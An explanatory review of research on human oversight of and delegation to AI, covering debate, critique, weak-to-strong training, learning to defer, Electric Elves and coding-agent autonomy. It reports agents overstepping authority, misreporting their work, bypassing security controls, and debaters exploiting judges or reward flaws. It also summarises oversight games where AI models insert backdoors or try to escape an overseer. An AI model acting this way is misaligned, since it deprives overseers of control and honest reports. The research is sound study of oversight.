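Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried splitting tasks for human raters. They used 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a chatbot was being deceptive. They adapted the subtask method that Xu and colleagues had tested, and the model Gemini suggested answers to subtasks where its confidence was high. The most common answer among three raters was correct 64.5 per cent of the time with this help and 62.5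 per cent without it.

Despite the small improvement, raters did worse with help where human judgement was most valuable. On questions that Gemini answered wrongly on its own, they were right 21.8 per cent of the time with help and 36.2 per cent without. They also recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe plans with help, 84.9 per cent compared with 89.7 per cent. On one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Showing raters three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, another model, led to a similar loss. These comparisons are observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. But if it did, labels collected this way would be poor training data, because they would tend to confirm the mistakes the developer wants to remove.

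Critique gives the judge a reason to doubt an answer. Elasky and colleagues tested it with AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding a critic improved judgements in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Judges in these three pairings accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is useful in training, because rewarding a flawed answer teaches the assistant to repeat the flaw.

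In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The experiment included only five pairings, so it is uncertain how widely these conditions apply, and it covered only tasks that programs can check.

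### Debate with human judges

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model decides between them. They hoped that true claims would be easier to defend than false ones, so that a judge could recognise the right answer without being able to work it out. In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but when everyone had the same information, it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

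Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people, using questions about ten scientific and technological developments that are not widely known. For each topic, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed, they recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs. Participants chose between two statements, read material written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The model either argued both sides in a debate or, in the comparison condition, acted as a single adviser arguing for one statement, whether true or false.

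| What participants did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Heard a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and decided alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with more weight for confident members | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three debate results are statistically significant, though the voting figures come from regrouping individual answers rather than from separate experiments. Voting helped because individuals were right more than half the time after a debate. When group members discussed the question after the debate, their accuracy did not improve further.

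The improvement is real but smaller than it looks. The people who read debates happened to start well below 50 per cent accuracy, so dropping their first answers and guessing at random would have gained them almost nine points. Those who heard a single adviser started higher and had less room to improve. A final accuracy of 57.6 per cent would also produce very noisy training labels. A developer could keep only the labels given with high confidence. Among people who had read a debate, judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of judgements were that confident.

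Replacing the people with AI judges gave inconsistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Increasing the panel from three AI judges to seven did not help. When a panel's judges were all copies of one model, those in the minority were more likely to give up their answer if it was correct than if it was incorrect. The opposite was true on panels of different models.

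A few researchers have begun using debate in training, where a model has many chances to learn what persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a problem, another criticises the solution, the first replies and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe the results as the first evidence that training through debate makes a model less likely to exploit flaws in its reward than training with ordinary AI feedback does. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which similar training improved mathematical reasoning, but debaters learned to exploit the judge.

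Theory does not guarantee that debaters will tell the truth. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a simplified game in which debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong but the truth is slightly easier to argue for. In this game, all the debaters tell the truth if there is an even number of them and lie if the number is odd.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

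Decomposition, critique and debate are meant to improve the labels, while weak-to-strong training uses flawed labels and relies on the stronger model to learn what the supervisor meant instead of copying its mistakes. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI had a GPT-2-level model supervise the far more capable GPT-4 on language tasks. The trained model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but short of what GPT-4 could do.

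OpenAI measured success as the share of the performance gap that the training recovered:

(trained model − weak supervisor) / (strong model's ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the trained model scores 80, the training has recovered two-thirds of the gap. Mai and colleagues object that the method assumes the supervisor can give useful feedback on at least some examples, which may not always be true. Shared human misconceptions are another difficulty, because a strong model can ignore careless mistakes that follow no pattern, but if raters always fall for the same kind of argument, it can learn that pattern too.

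In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight works as the supervised system's lead in ability over its overseer grows. They had AI models play four games in which one side tried to get past an overseer. They measured general ability on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten games in eleven.

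| Game | What the overseer had to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate seems to do best, but it succeeds only about half the time, which a judge could match by tossing a coin. The estimates assume that oversight proceeds in stages, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. The researchers chose the number of stages that gave the best chance of success. Every stage has to work, so if each of three stages succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all three succeed only 51 per cent of the time. For most games and gap sizes, the chance of success fell as the capability gap between the models grew.

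Some tasks favoured the overseer more than others. In debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the coding game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. The percentages do not apply directly to people. All the overseers were AI models, the attackers were following instructions to misbehave, and the estimates come from lines fitted to the results of simplified games.

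### Could a prediction of human judgement replace the judge?

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that getting AI systems to behave as people want is largely a human problem. Developers rely on human judgement throughout, from selecting training data and rating answers to auditing finished systems and supervising their work. The paper identifies five bottlenecks: biased judgements that vary with context, conflicting values, limited attention and throughput, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and the inability to verify work beyond one's expertise. Hiring more raters would mainly relieve the limits on attention and throughput. The researchers look to the cognitive and social sciences for ways to address the other four.

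One objection to this view is that an AI that understood people well enough would not need to ask for their judgment. It could learn to predict a committee's verdict on a proposal as it predicts other events, and if its predictions were accurate, the committee would not have to meet. It could even predict what the members would decide after a month of study, which would be too expensive to fund at scale during training. The system also could not manipulate the committee, because the committee would never meet.

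Reward models already predict human ratings in a limited way, and they have saved people an enormous amount of rating. But their predictions can be accurate for ordinary answers and fail for the unusual ones that optimisation finds, and the developer discovers the failure only by asking people about those answers. A model that predicted hasty raters perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Predicting careful judgement would be better, but testing those predictions requires examples of careful judgement on difficult cases, which take an hour or a day each to label.

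A good predictor could still reduce the need for human judgement to a small, well-chosen sample of cases. When the question is factual, such as whether a bridge will hold, later events can also test the prediction. But other questions depend on what people are willing to endorse, such as whether an insurer should pay a bereaved customer whose policy has just lapsed. People's answers may change over the years, and a model trained on their old answers could not detect the change unless someone asked them again.

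## Why is delegation to these systems fixed in advance and one-directional?

Developers often fix the division of work in advance because a fixed division is easier to build, test and audit. Systems also tend to carry out instructions without questioning them, partly because of how developers train them. Both cause errors when a case differs from what the designer expected. But fixed, one-way delegation describes older tools better than present-day agents, which choose their own methods and can ask questions.

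### Two tests

Delegation is fixed in advance if the division of work can't change in response to evidence that emerges during the task. It is one-directional if the system can't send back a question, objection, refusal or counter-proposal that changes the assignment. A system that can only send back progress reports still has one-directional delegation, because those reports don't change the assignment.

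| System | Can the division of work change during the task? | Can the system send back something that changes the assignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tool | No, it analyses every file in the same way | No, it returns a sum even if the invoice is illegible |
| Rule-based workflow | Only along branches that someone wrote beforehand | Only for listed reasons, such as a missing signature |
| Coding assistant with a permission list | Yes, but only if the programmer changes the list | In part, since it can request permission for a command |
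| Present-day agent | Yes for its methods, usually not for its formal permissions | Yes, though it may simply comply |

The workflow and the coding assistant are mixed cases. A workflow that sends every claim above £1,000 to an officer responds to the file, but it will pay a suspicious £900 claim if nobody wrote a rule for suspicious claims. The coding assistant can ask whether it may delete a folder, and the programmer can say no, but that exchange settles only one command and doesn't warn the programmer if the whole task is a mistake.

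Present-day agents fit this description least well. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier automated systems worked with a fixed set of actions and predefined workflows. Agents instead receive loose instructions such as "fix a piece of code", so the user gives them considerable discretion, intentionally or not.

This flexibility also causes problems. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 4,367 in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. Some agents overstepped their authority, some misreported what they had done, and some used time and computing power without making progress. The posts show what kinds of failure occur but not how often, since people are more likely to write about bad experiences. In a follow-up study with 73 experienced users,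 participants thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. These agents change the division of work during a task, but sometimes without the user's agreement.

### Learning when to pass a case to a person

In rejection learning, a model passes a case to a person purely because its own confidence is low. This ignores how good the person is at cases where the model is uncertain. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting a type of skin cancer without the usual pigment. If the doctor is even worse, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

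Their alternative, learning to defer, takes both sides' errors into account. It has a predictor, which proposes an answer, and a rule for passing cases to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the combined loss, in its simplest form, as

L = average of [(1 − r)·E<sub>tool</sub> + r·E<sub>person</sub>]

For each case, r is 1 if the system passes it to the person and 0 otherwise. E<sub>tool</sub> is 1 if the predictor's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and E<sub>person</sub> does the same for the person's answer. The loss is therefore the whole system's error rate, counting only the answer that takes effect. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is lowest when the system passes a case to the person whenever the person is at least as likely as the predictor to be right. Training on this loss directly is computationally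 hard, so they devised a smoother substitute that leads to the same rule.

Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims of three kinds.

| Kind of claim | Number | Tool is right | Officer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreens | 70 | 99% | 97% |
| Water damage | 20 | 80% | 90% |
| Claims with foreign invoices | 10 | 60% | 55% |

On average, the tool alone would get 91.3 claims right and the officer alone 91.4. If the tool referred to the officer every claim where its confidence was below 85 per cent, she would read 30 claims and the two together would get 92.8 right. Learning to defer would get 93.3 right and take a third less of her time, because it would send her only the 20 water-damage claims and leave the foreign invoices with the tool.

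The predictor and the rule can also be trained together, so that the predictor specializes in the cases it will keep. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a predictor too simple to handle both. If the expert already classifies the larger group perfectly, the system performs best when the predictor learns the smaller one.

### What learning to defer keeps fixed

The method can find a better division of work than a person would guess, but the division stays fixed once training ends. Madras and colleagues treat the human decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and the system learns about that person from past decisions. If the officer gets better at reading foreign invoices, or a new officer replaces her, the rule will still divide claims based on those past decisions.

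That picture is hard to update. Leitão (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, notes that the usual methods need a decision from every person on every training case. In an ordinary office only one officer handles each claim, so daily work doesn't produce the data for an update. Leitão also warns that a predictor trained to specialise makes the system brittle. If the officer who handles water damage is ill, the tool has to decide claims it was trained to leave to that officer.

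The basic method also doesn't limit how much of the person's time it uses. If the officer were better than the tool at every kind of claim, the rule would send her every claim. Mozannar and Sontag allow for a penalty each time the system consults the expert, so that it passes on a case only if the gain is large enough. This reduces referrals on average, but it wouldn't stop 200 from arriving on a day when she can read 80. The rule also doesn't account for her becoming less accurate as she tires.

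After the hand-over, the officer decides alone. In the basic model, the system doesn't explain why it handed over the claim, and she can't return part of the work. If the only difficulty is an illegible invoice, she might want to obtain a clear copy and let the tool finish the calculation, but learning to defer has no step for this.

### Assigning cases when people's time is limited

A later method, DeCCaF, accounts for team members' limited time and makes the data easier to collect (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*). A classifier estimates the right answer for each case, a second model estimates how likely each team member is to decide that case correctly, and an assigner distributes the cases. The second model can learn from records in which only one person decided each case, which are the kind an office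 already has.

The employer sets how many cases each person can take that day. Within those limits, the assigner searches for the distribution of the whole batch with the highest expected number of correct decisions, or the least expected harm if some errors are worse than others. It assigns the cases together because the best person for one case may be more useful on another.

Suppose two officers can each take one more claim. Anna has a 95 per cent chance of getting the first claim right and Ben has a 94 per cent chance. On the second, Anna's chance is 90 per cent and Ben's is 60 per cent. A system that assigned claims one at a time would give the first to Anna and leave the second to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the claims would raise this to 1.84.

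Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications for bank accounts that an automatic screen had flagged as possible fraud. Across six scenarios, with different error costs and numbers of flagged applications, DeCCaF did about as well as the alternatives or better. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 per cent. However, the nine fraud analysts on each team were simulated, and a formula generated their mistakes. The test also gave each analyst and the classifier roughly a tenth of the flagged cases, so it doesn't show how much human time the method could save.

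Alves and colleagues train the classifier on all kinds of case, so it is better prepared to cover for absent staff. But their method still assigns the whole batch before anyone starts reading. It limits each officer's cases by number, not time, so an injury claim that takes two hours uses no more of the allowance than one that takes six minutes. If an officer discovers halfway through a case that a colleague would handle it better, the method doesn't provide a way to transfer it.

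Researchers are relaxing more of these assumptions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who vary over time, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) considers deferring to an expert who also receives advice. These methods would make the hand-over less crude, but giving the expert advice is still not the same as discussing with them who should do the work.

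### The office assistants that asked only once

Learning to defer also assumes that the person will answer. A group at the University of Southern California found that people sometimes did not when it built software assistants for its own office. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system, Electric Elves. Each researcher had an assistant named Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. It reached people through their office computers, handheld organisers and mobile phones.

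The first version of Friday learned two sets of rules from its user's earlier choices, one for deciding what to do and the other for deciding whether to do it or ask the user. The choice between acting and asking was final. If Friday asked and the user didn't reply, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues waited in the meeting room without knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers then changed Friday to act by itself if the user hadn't replied within five minutes.

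This reduced the waiting but led to some mistakes. One Friday assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from a few examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A fourth postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its rule correctly, but the rule left out the annoyance to everyone else.

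Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single transfer of control was the wrong design, because the person might be unavailable and the software might know too little to decide well. They instead planned sequences in which control can pass back and forth until the person or the software decides. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to gain time, ask again, and act only if there was still no answer. The researchers compared such plans by weighing the likely quality of each decision, the chance of a reply, the harm from waiting, and the disruption from changing the arrangements.

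The table shows the values their model gave four plans for a small meeting in which the user had an active part.

| Plan | User is in the office | User is away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | −277 | About −60 million |
| Ask, then act if there is no answer | 41.9 | 31.4 |
| Ask, postpone the meeting, then act if there is no answer | 42.05 | 28.0 |

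The penalty for waiting is enormous because it is assumed to grow exponentially, so the exact figure means little. The useful result is that asking the user and then taking back control beats both of the original choices, and that the best plan depends on where the user is. The old five-minute limit also let Friday ask and then act, but it was the same in every situation and didn't account for how much damage a wrong action could do.

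Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users about half of the meetings were postponed or cancelled. Friday usually made at least half of these changes by itself. With the planned sequences in place, the assistants never repeated the serious errors of the first version, and their remaining mistakes were typically asking a few minutes too early. These results from real use are encouraging, but the users included the system's designers and there was no comparison group. Some users also began arriving early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

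The new version was not rigid by the first test, because the right to make a decision could move as the meeting approached. It was less clearly two-directional, because Friday could ask for a decision or change the deadline but could not object to the job itself.

Later research has often kept to simpler arrangements. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies, published between 2007 and 2024, of people working with software agents or robots. The agents mostly carried out tasks or coordinated human members of a team. The review found that many studies neglected adaptability and that earlier frameworks tended to treat the team as fixed. The studies come from human-computer interaction research, so the pattern may not hold for commercial products.

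### Why a compliant system doesn't object

Even a system that can send back an objection may not do so. Tomašev and colleagues explain this with two ideas from the study of human organisations.

The zone of indifference is the range of instructions that someone who has accepted another person's authority will carry out without thinking critically about them. In an AI system, safety training and the developer's standing instructions determine what falls within this zone. The model refuses requests that clearly break a rule and complies with the rest, including requests that are permitted but foolish.

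Suppose a claims manager tells an agent to refuse every claim whose invoice has not arrived within 30 days. The instruction follows company policy, so no safety filter blocks it. But the office scanner has been broken for two weeks, and the missing invoices are in a box beside it. The agent's records show that no invoices have arrived in that time, which would make a careful clerk suspicious. If the agent checks only whether each file contains an invoice, it will send the refusals anyway.

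The danger grows when agents delegate in a chain. The manager's agent might tell a second agent to select the files, and the second might tell a third to write the letters. The third agent gets a list of claims to refuse but may not get the dates. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in such a chain can become an "unthinking router" that passes a misunderstanding on to the next.

An authority gradient is a difference in rank, experience or ability that is large enough to hinder communication. The term comes from aviation, where a junior pilot may hesitate to point out a captain's mistake. The senior person can also cause errors by overestimating what the junior one knows and leaving out necessary details. Similarly, a capable AI agent may give a weaker one a task that is too hard for it. The weaker agent may accept because its training favours following instructions and because models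 tend to agree with whoever instructs them, a fault known as sycophancy. It may accept such a task from a person for the same reasons.

Training on human ratings could plausibly produce this reluctance. If raters prefer a finished refusal letter to a question about whether the refusal is justified, the reward model will learn to score such questions low. A rater who sees only the instruction and the letter has no reason to know about the scanner.

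Tomašev and colleagues argue by analogy and do not measure how often AI systems fail to challenge a poor request. The failed multi-agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed offer some indirect support, since the agents rarely acted on evidence that something had gone wrong, but they may have overlooked that evidence or failed to understand it. The analogy is also limited because a junior pilot may keep quiet for fear of the captain, while a model may fail to object because of its training or a lack of context. Encouraging the model to speak up may therefore not be enough.

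### The case for a fixed division of work

An employer may have good reasons to choose fixed delegation, such as predictability. A workflow with three yes-or-no branches has at most eight routes, and a tester can try them all. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences, so testers can only sample them.

Flexibility may also add little if conditions hardly change. Electric Elves ran auctions to find a presenter for research meetings, and at first the software planned afresh when to close each one. The auctions were so similar that Scerri and colleagues could replace the planner with three lines of code, which consulted the human team leader and made the decision itself if the leader didn't answer. On records of three past auctions, this code closed bidding with 26, 20 and 23 per cent of the available time left, compared with 25, 14 and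 29 per cent for the planner. Tomašev and colleagues generally favour adaptive delegation, but they too accept rigid checking procedures in stable settings.

A fixed division of work is also easier to audit. If an officer must approve every payment above £1,000, an auditor can find violations by comparing the list of payments with the list of approvals. If the officer and the system can change who does what on each claim, the auditor also needs a record of every change and the reason for it. Clear roles also help establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

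Fixed limits also reduce the harm a system can do. A tool that may pay at most £200 per claim and 100 claims a day can't lose more than £20,000 a day. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter limits for actions that are hard to undo. Some users of Electric Elves forbade their software assistant, Friday, to move meetings to lunchtime or to act without asking in certain situations. Friday then looked for the best plan within these rules, which shows that a system can have firm limits on its authority and still be flexible in how it works.

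A fixed rule makes the procedure predictable, but the result may still be bad. The assistant that postponed a meeting almost 50 times did what its rule required. Limits on its authority would have made that failure smaller and easier to trace, but they would not have corrected the rule.

These advantages mostly support fixing in advance what a system may do, and give much less reason to prevent it from asking questions or handing work back. A claims tool that hands back an illegible invoice with a question gains no power to pay anyone, and an auditor can read the question along with the rest of the file.

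The main argument against such questions is that they take human time. For short, routine, low-stakes tasks, the time spent discussing the assignment can be worth more than the task itself. In the office where one officer covers 800 claims a day, 80 referrals of 6 minutes each already fill her 480 minutes. If the tool also asked her a one-minute question about one claim in twenty, the questions would take 40 minutes and leave her time for only 73 referrals. The insurer would gain only if the questions prevented more harm than the seven displaced referrals would have, or if they made some of those referrals unnecessary.

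## Can delegation adapt during a task and run in both directions?

Delegation can already adapt during a task and run in both directions to some extent. Coding agents stop to ask questions, and in experiments AI systems have improved results by handing selected cases to people. Few systems can renegotiate the terms of a job once it has begun, and the most ambitious proposals for this remain untested. Every question takes someone's time, though a good one can save more time than it takes to answer.

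### Act, ask or do nothing

In the 1990s, designers disagreed about whether software should wait for users to operate it or act on their behalf. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining the two in mixed-initiative interfaces, where either the person or the software can take the next step. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read the email a person had open, estimated how likely they were to want a meeting, and could fill in the appointment.

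LookOut could act, ask the user first, or do nothing. Horvitz's rule was to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an appointment that the user wants is worth 1, an unwanted one is worth −4 because someone has to cancel it and apologise, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking costs c and reveals what the user wants. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, then

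value of acting = p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

value of asking = p − c

Asking is worth p − c because the software goes ahead only if the user says yes. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above c, and better than acting without asking when p is below 1 − c/4.

| Cost of asking | Do nothing | Ask | Act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | p below 0.1 | p from 0.1 to 0.975 | p above 0.975 |
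| 0.5 | p below 0.5 | p from 0.5 to 0.875 | p above 0.875 |
| 0.8 or more | p below 0.8 | Never | p above 0.8 |

As the user's attention becomes scarcer, the range of probabilities in which the software should ask first shrinks from both ends. The software skips more appointments that the user might have wanted, and it schedules more of the likely ones without checking. When the probability p that the user wants an appointment is 0.9, the software should ask if the penalty for a question is 0.1 but act without asking if the penalty is 0.5, even though one in ten of those appointments will be unwanted.

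How much disruption a question causes depends on when the software asks it. LookOut waited before offering help, and it waited longer after a long message to give the user time to read it. When a claims officer has an empty queue, answering a question takes up only her time, but when she is busy 90 per cent of the time, the same question also delays everyone waiting. A fixed rule such as "always ask above £1,000" does not account for this difference.

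### When AI hands cases to people

Learning to defer lets a model choose which cases go to a person, but people could instead choose which cases go to the model. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches in a classification task on which the AI alone did better than people alone. People and the AI together did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to hand over, but not when people chose.

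Fügener and colleagues attribute participants' bad delegation choices to a lack of metaknowledge, meaning that participants could not judge correctly what they were good at. Distrust of algorithms doesn't explain these choices, since *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, a 2019 version of the paper, reports that participants tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy they had been given. The AI, by contrast, benefited even from working with people who were poor at the task.

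A made-up example shows why this matters. An officer has 100 claims and can pass any of them to a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time. She is right on 95 per cent of the 40 claims she understands well and on 55 per cent of the other 60. If she keeps the 40 and passes on the 60, she and the tool together get 86 right, more than the 80 the tool would get alone. If she tries to do this but can't tell which claims she understands, and so passes on 60 at random, they get only about 76 right.

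A model can avoid this problem by ranking cases by its own confidence, if that confidence is a useful guide. The tests on deception showed that it often isn't, so the result does not mean that AI should always assign the work.

In a study of 196 participants, *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated selected cases to them, whether or not they knew it had done so. This is evidence against the concern that employees might resent a machine that assigns their work. The researchers traced both improvements to self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do the task well. One plausible reason is that the AI passed on cases that suited them.

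Conditions outside the laboratory can be much worse. Tomašev and colleagues point to ride-hailing and logistics companies, whose software allocates tasks, sets performance targets and enforces rules of behaviour. They cite a growing literature that links such systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs. *Task delegation from AI to humans*, based on a literature review and interviews, identifies tensions specific to AI delegating to people. It calls for remedies beyond the usual ones for conflicts between employers and the people who act for them.

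A driver who must accept every job the app assigns can't negotiate the terms, just as a claims tool can't. Letting the AI delegate to people therefore changes who assigns the work, but it doesn't make delegation run in both directions.

### Learning the goal during the task

LookOut and learning to defer both start from a decision that someone has already defined, such as whether to make an appointment. An assistance game instead treats the goal as uncertain. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the robot has to work out the goal from what the person does.

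A robot that is uncertain about the goal it is supposed to serve has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction, because it can learn more about the goal from each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the person also has a reason to teach, because actions that reveal the goal can sometimes produce better results than the actions that would be best if the person were working alone.

Suppose an assistant that writes refusal letters assigns equal probability to the manager wanting them sympathetic and wanting them brief. The manager adds an expression of sympathy to a draft. If the assistant estimates that a manager who wants sympathetic letters would make this edit 80 per cent of the time, and one who wants brief letters 10 per cent of the time, the odds in favour of sympathy become 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. A second, independent edit of the same kind raises the odds to 64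 to 1, a probability of about 0.98.

With the values in the LookOut example and a penalty of 0.1 for asking a question, the assistant should still ask after one edit but can act after two, because by then it has passed the threshold of 0.975. The manager did not have to answer questions, since correcting the drafts supplied the information.

The assistant can reach the wrong conclusion if its assumptions about the manager are wrong. If both letters went to bereaved customers, the edits are little evidence of how to write to someone with a broken windscreen. The Electric Elves assistant that cancelled the meeting with the division director made a similar mistake. The assistant can also be misled if the manager approves drafts without reading them. Her approval is then no evidence of what she wants, and an assistant that treats it as agreement will become confident without good reason.

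For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in simple settings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled a much larger one, set in the building game Minecraft. The assistant helps a person build a structure without being told which of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible structures the person has in mind. It predicts the person's next actions and the rewards of different moves, then plans ahead much like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go.

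The assistant did better than ones trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. This is good evidence that an assistant can adapt to an unstated goal in a complicated setting. But players can quickly remove a misplaced block, so the result may not apply to work where mistakes are harder to undo, such as insurance, where an insurer may never recover a mistaken payment. The number of actions also leaves out the time players spent watching the assistant.

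### What happens when coding agents can ask

Many people already have conversations of this kind with coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users supervised its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026, when it still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

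Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove that individual users change in this way. People who keep using the agent for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start, and they may give it harder tasks that need more correction. A higher rate of interruption also doesn't show that they step in at the right moments.

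The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
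| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Delegation to Claude Code ran in both directions, since many of the agent's stops gave the user a chance to change the assignment. But in about a third of human interruptions, users supplied context or corrections that the agent had continued without. The agent probably should have asked for some of these, though in other cases it may have been unable to tell that anything was missing. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may also ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often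 it stops.

Anthropic could also examine individual actions, but not whole sessions, in products that other companies had built on its models. Claude detected some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. These figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. The share may fall because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so the drop does not show that people ignored difficult work.

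Most of the evidence comes from programming, where a developer can run the code and undo a change. Anthropic expects the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Complaints and preferences

People mind an unnecessary question much less than an unauthorised action. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected, 276 of the 6,623 reported failures involved an agent that took a consequential step without asking, and 81 involved one that asked when it should have carried on. That may be because people are less inclined to post about needless questions, but the 73 experienced users in the follow-up study also rated such questions among the least serious failures, at an average of 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for bypassing security controls.

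These ratings support setting a higher penalty for unwanted actions than for questions, as in the LookOut example. But they apply to single incidents, and a person who answers fifty needless questions a day may mind them more.

Some users had set their own rules for the agent. One told it not to write code until the two of them had agreed on the scope, limited its time and number of attempts, and required approval before it expanded the task. Such rules work only if the agent follows them. Departures from an agreed or expected course of action made up 11.5 per cent of the reported failures, and breaches of explicit instructions made up another 13 per cent.

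How much people want to delegate to AI depends on the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), 289 American adults who had used AI each considered nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than professional work or matters of physical and mental health.

People favoured more automation when they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money, and less when they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Privacy concerns varied widely between areas but did not independently predict how much automation people wanted. In written answers, participants often said they wanted the AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved, oversaw it or made the final decision.

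Wheeler and colleagues also describe an audit by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary.

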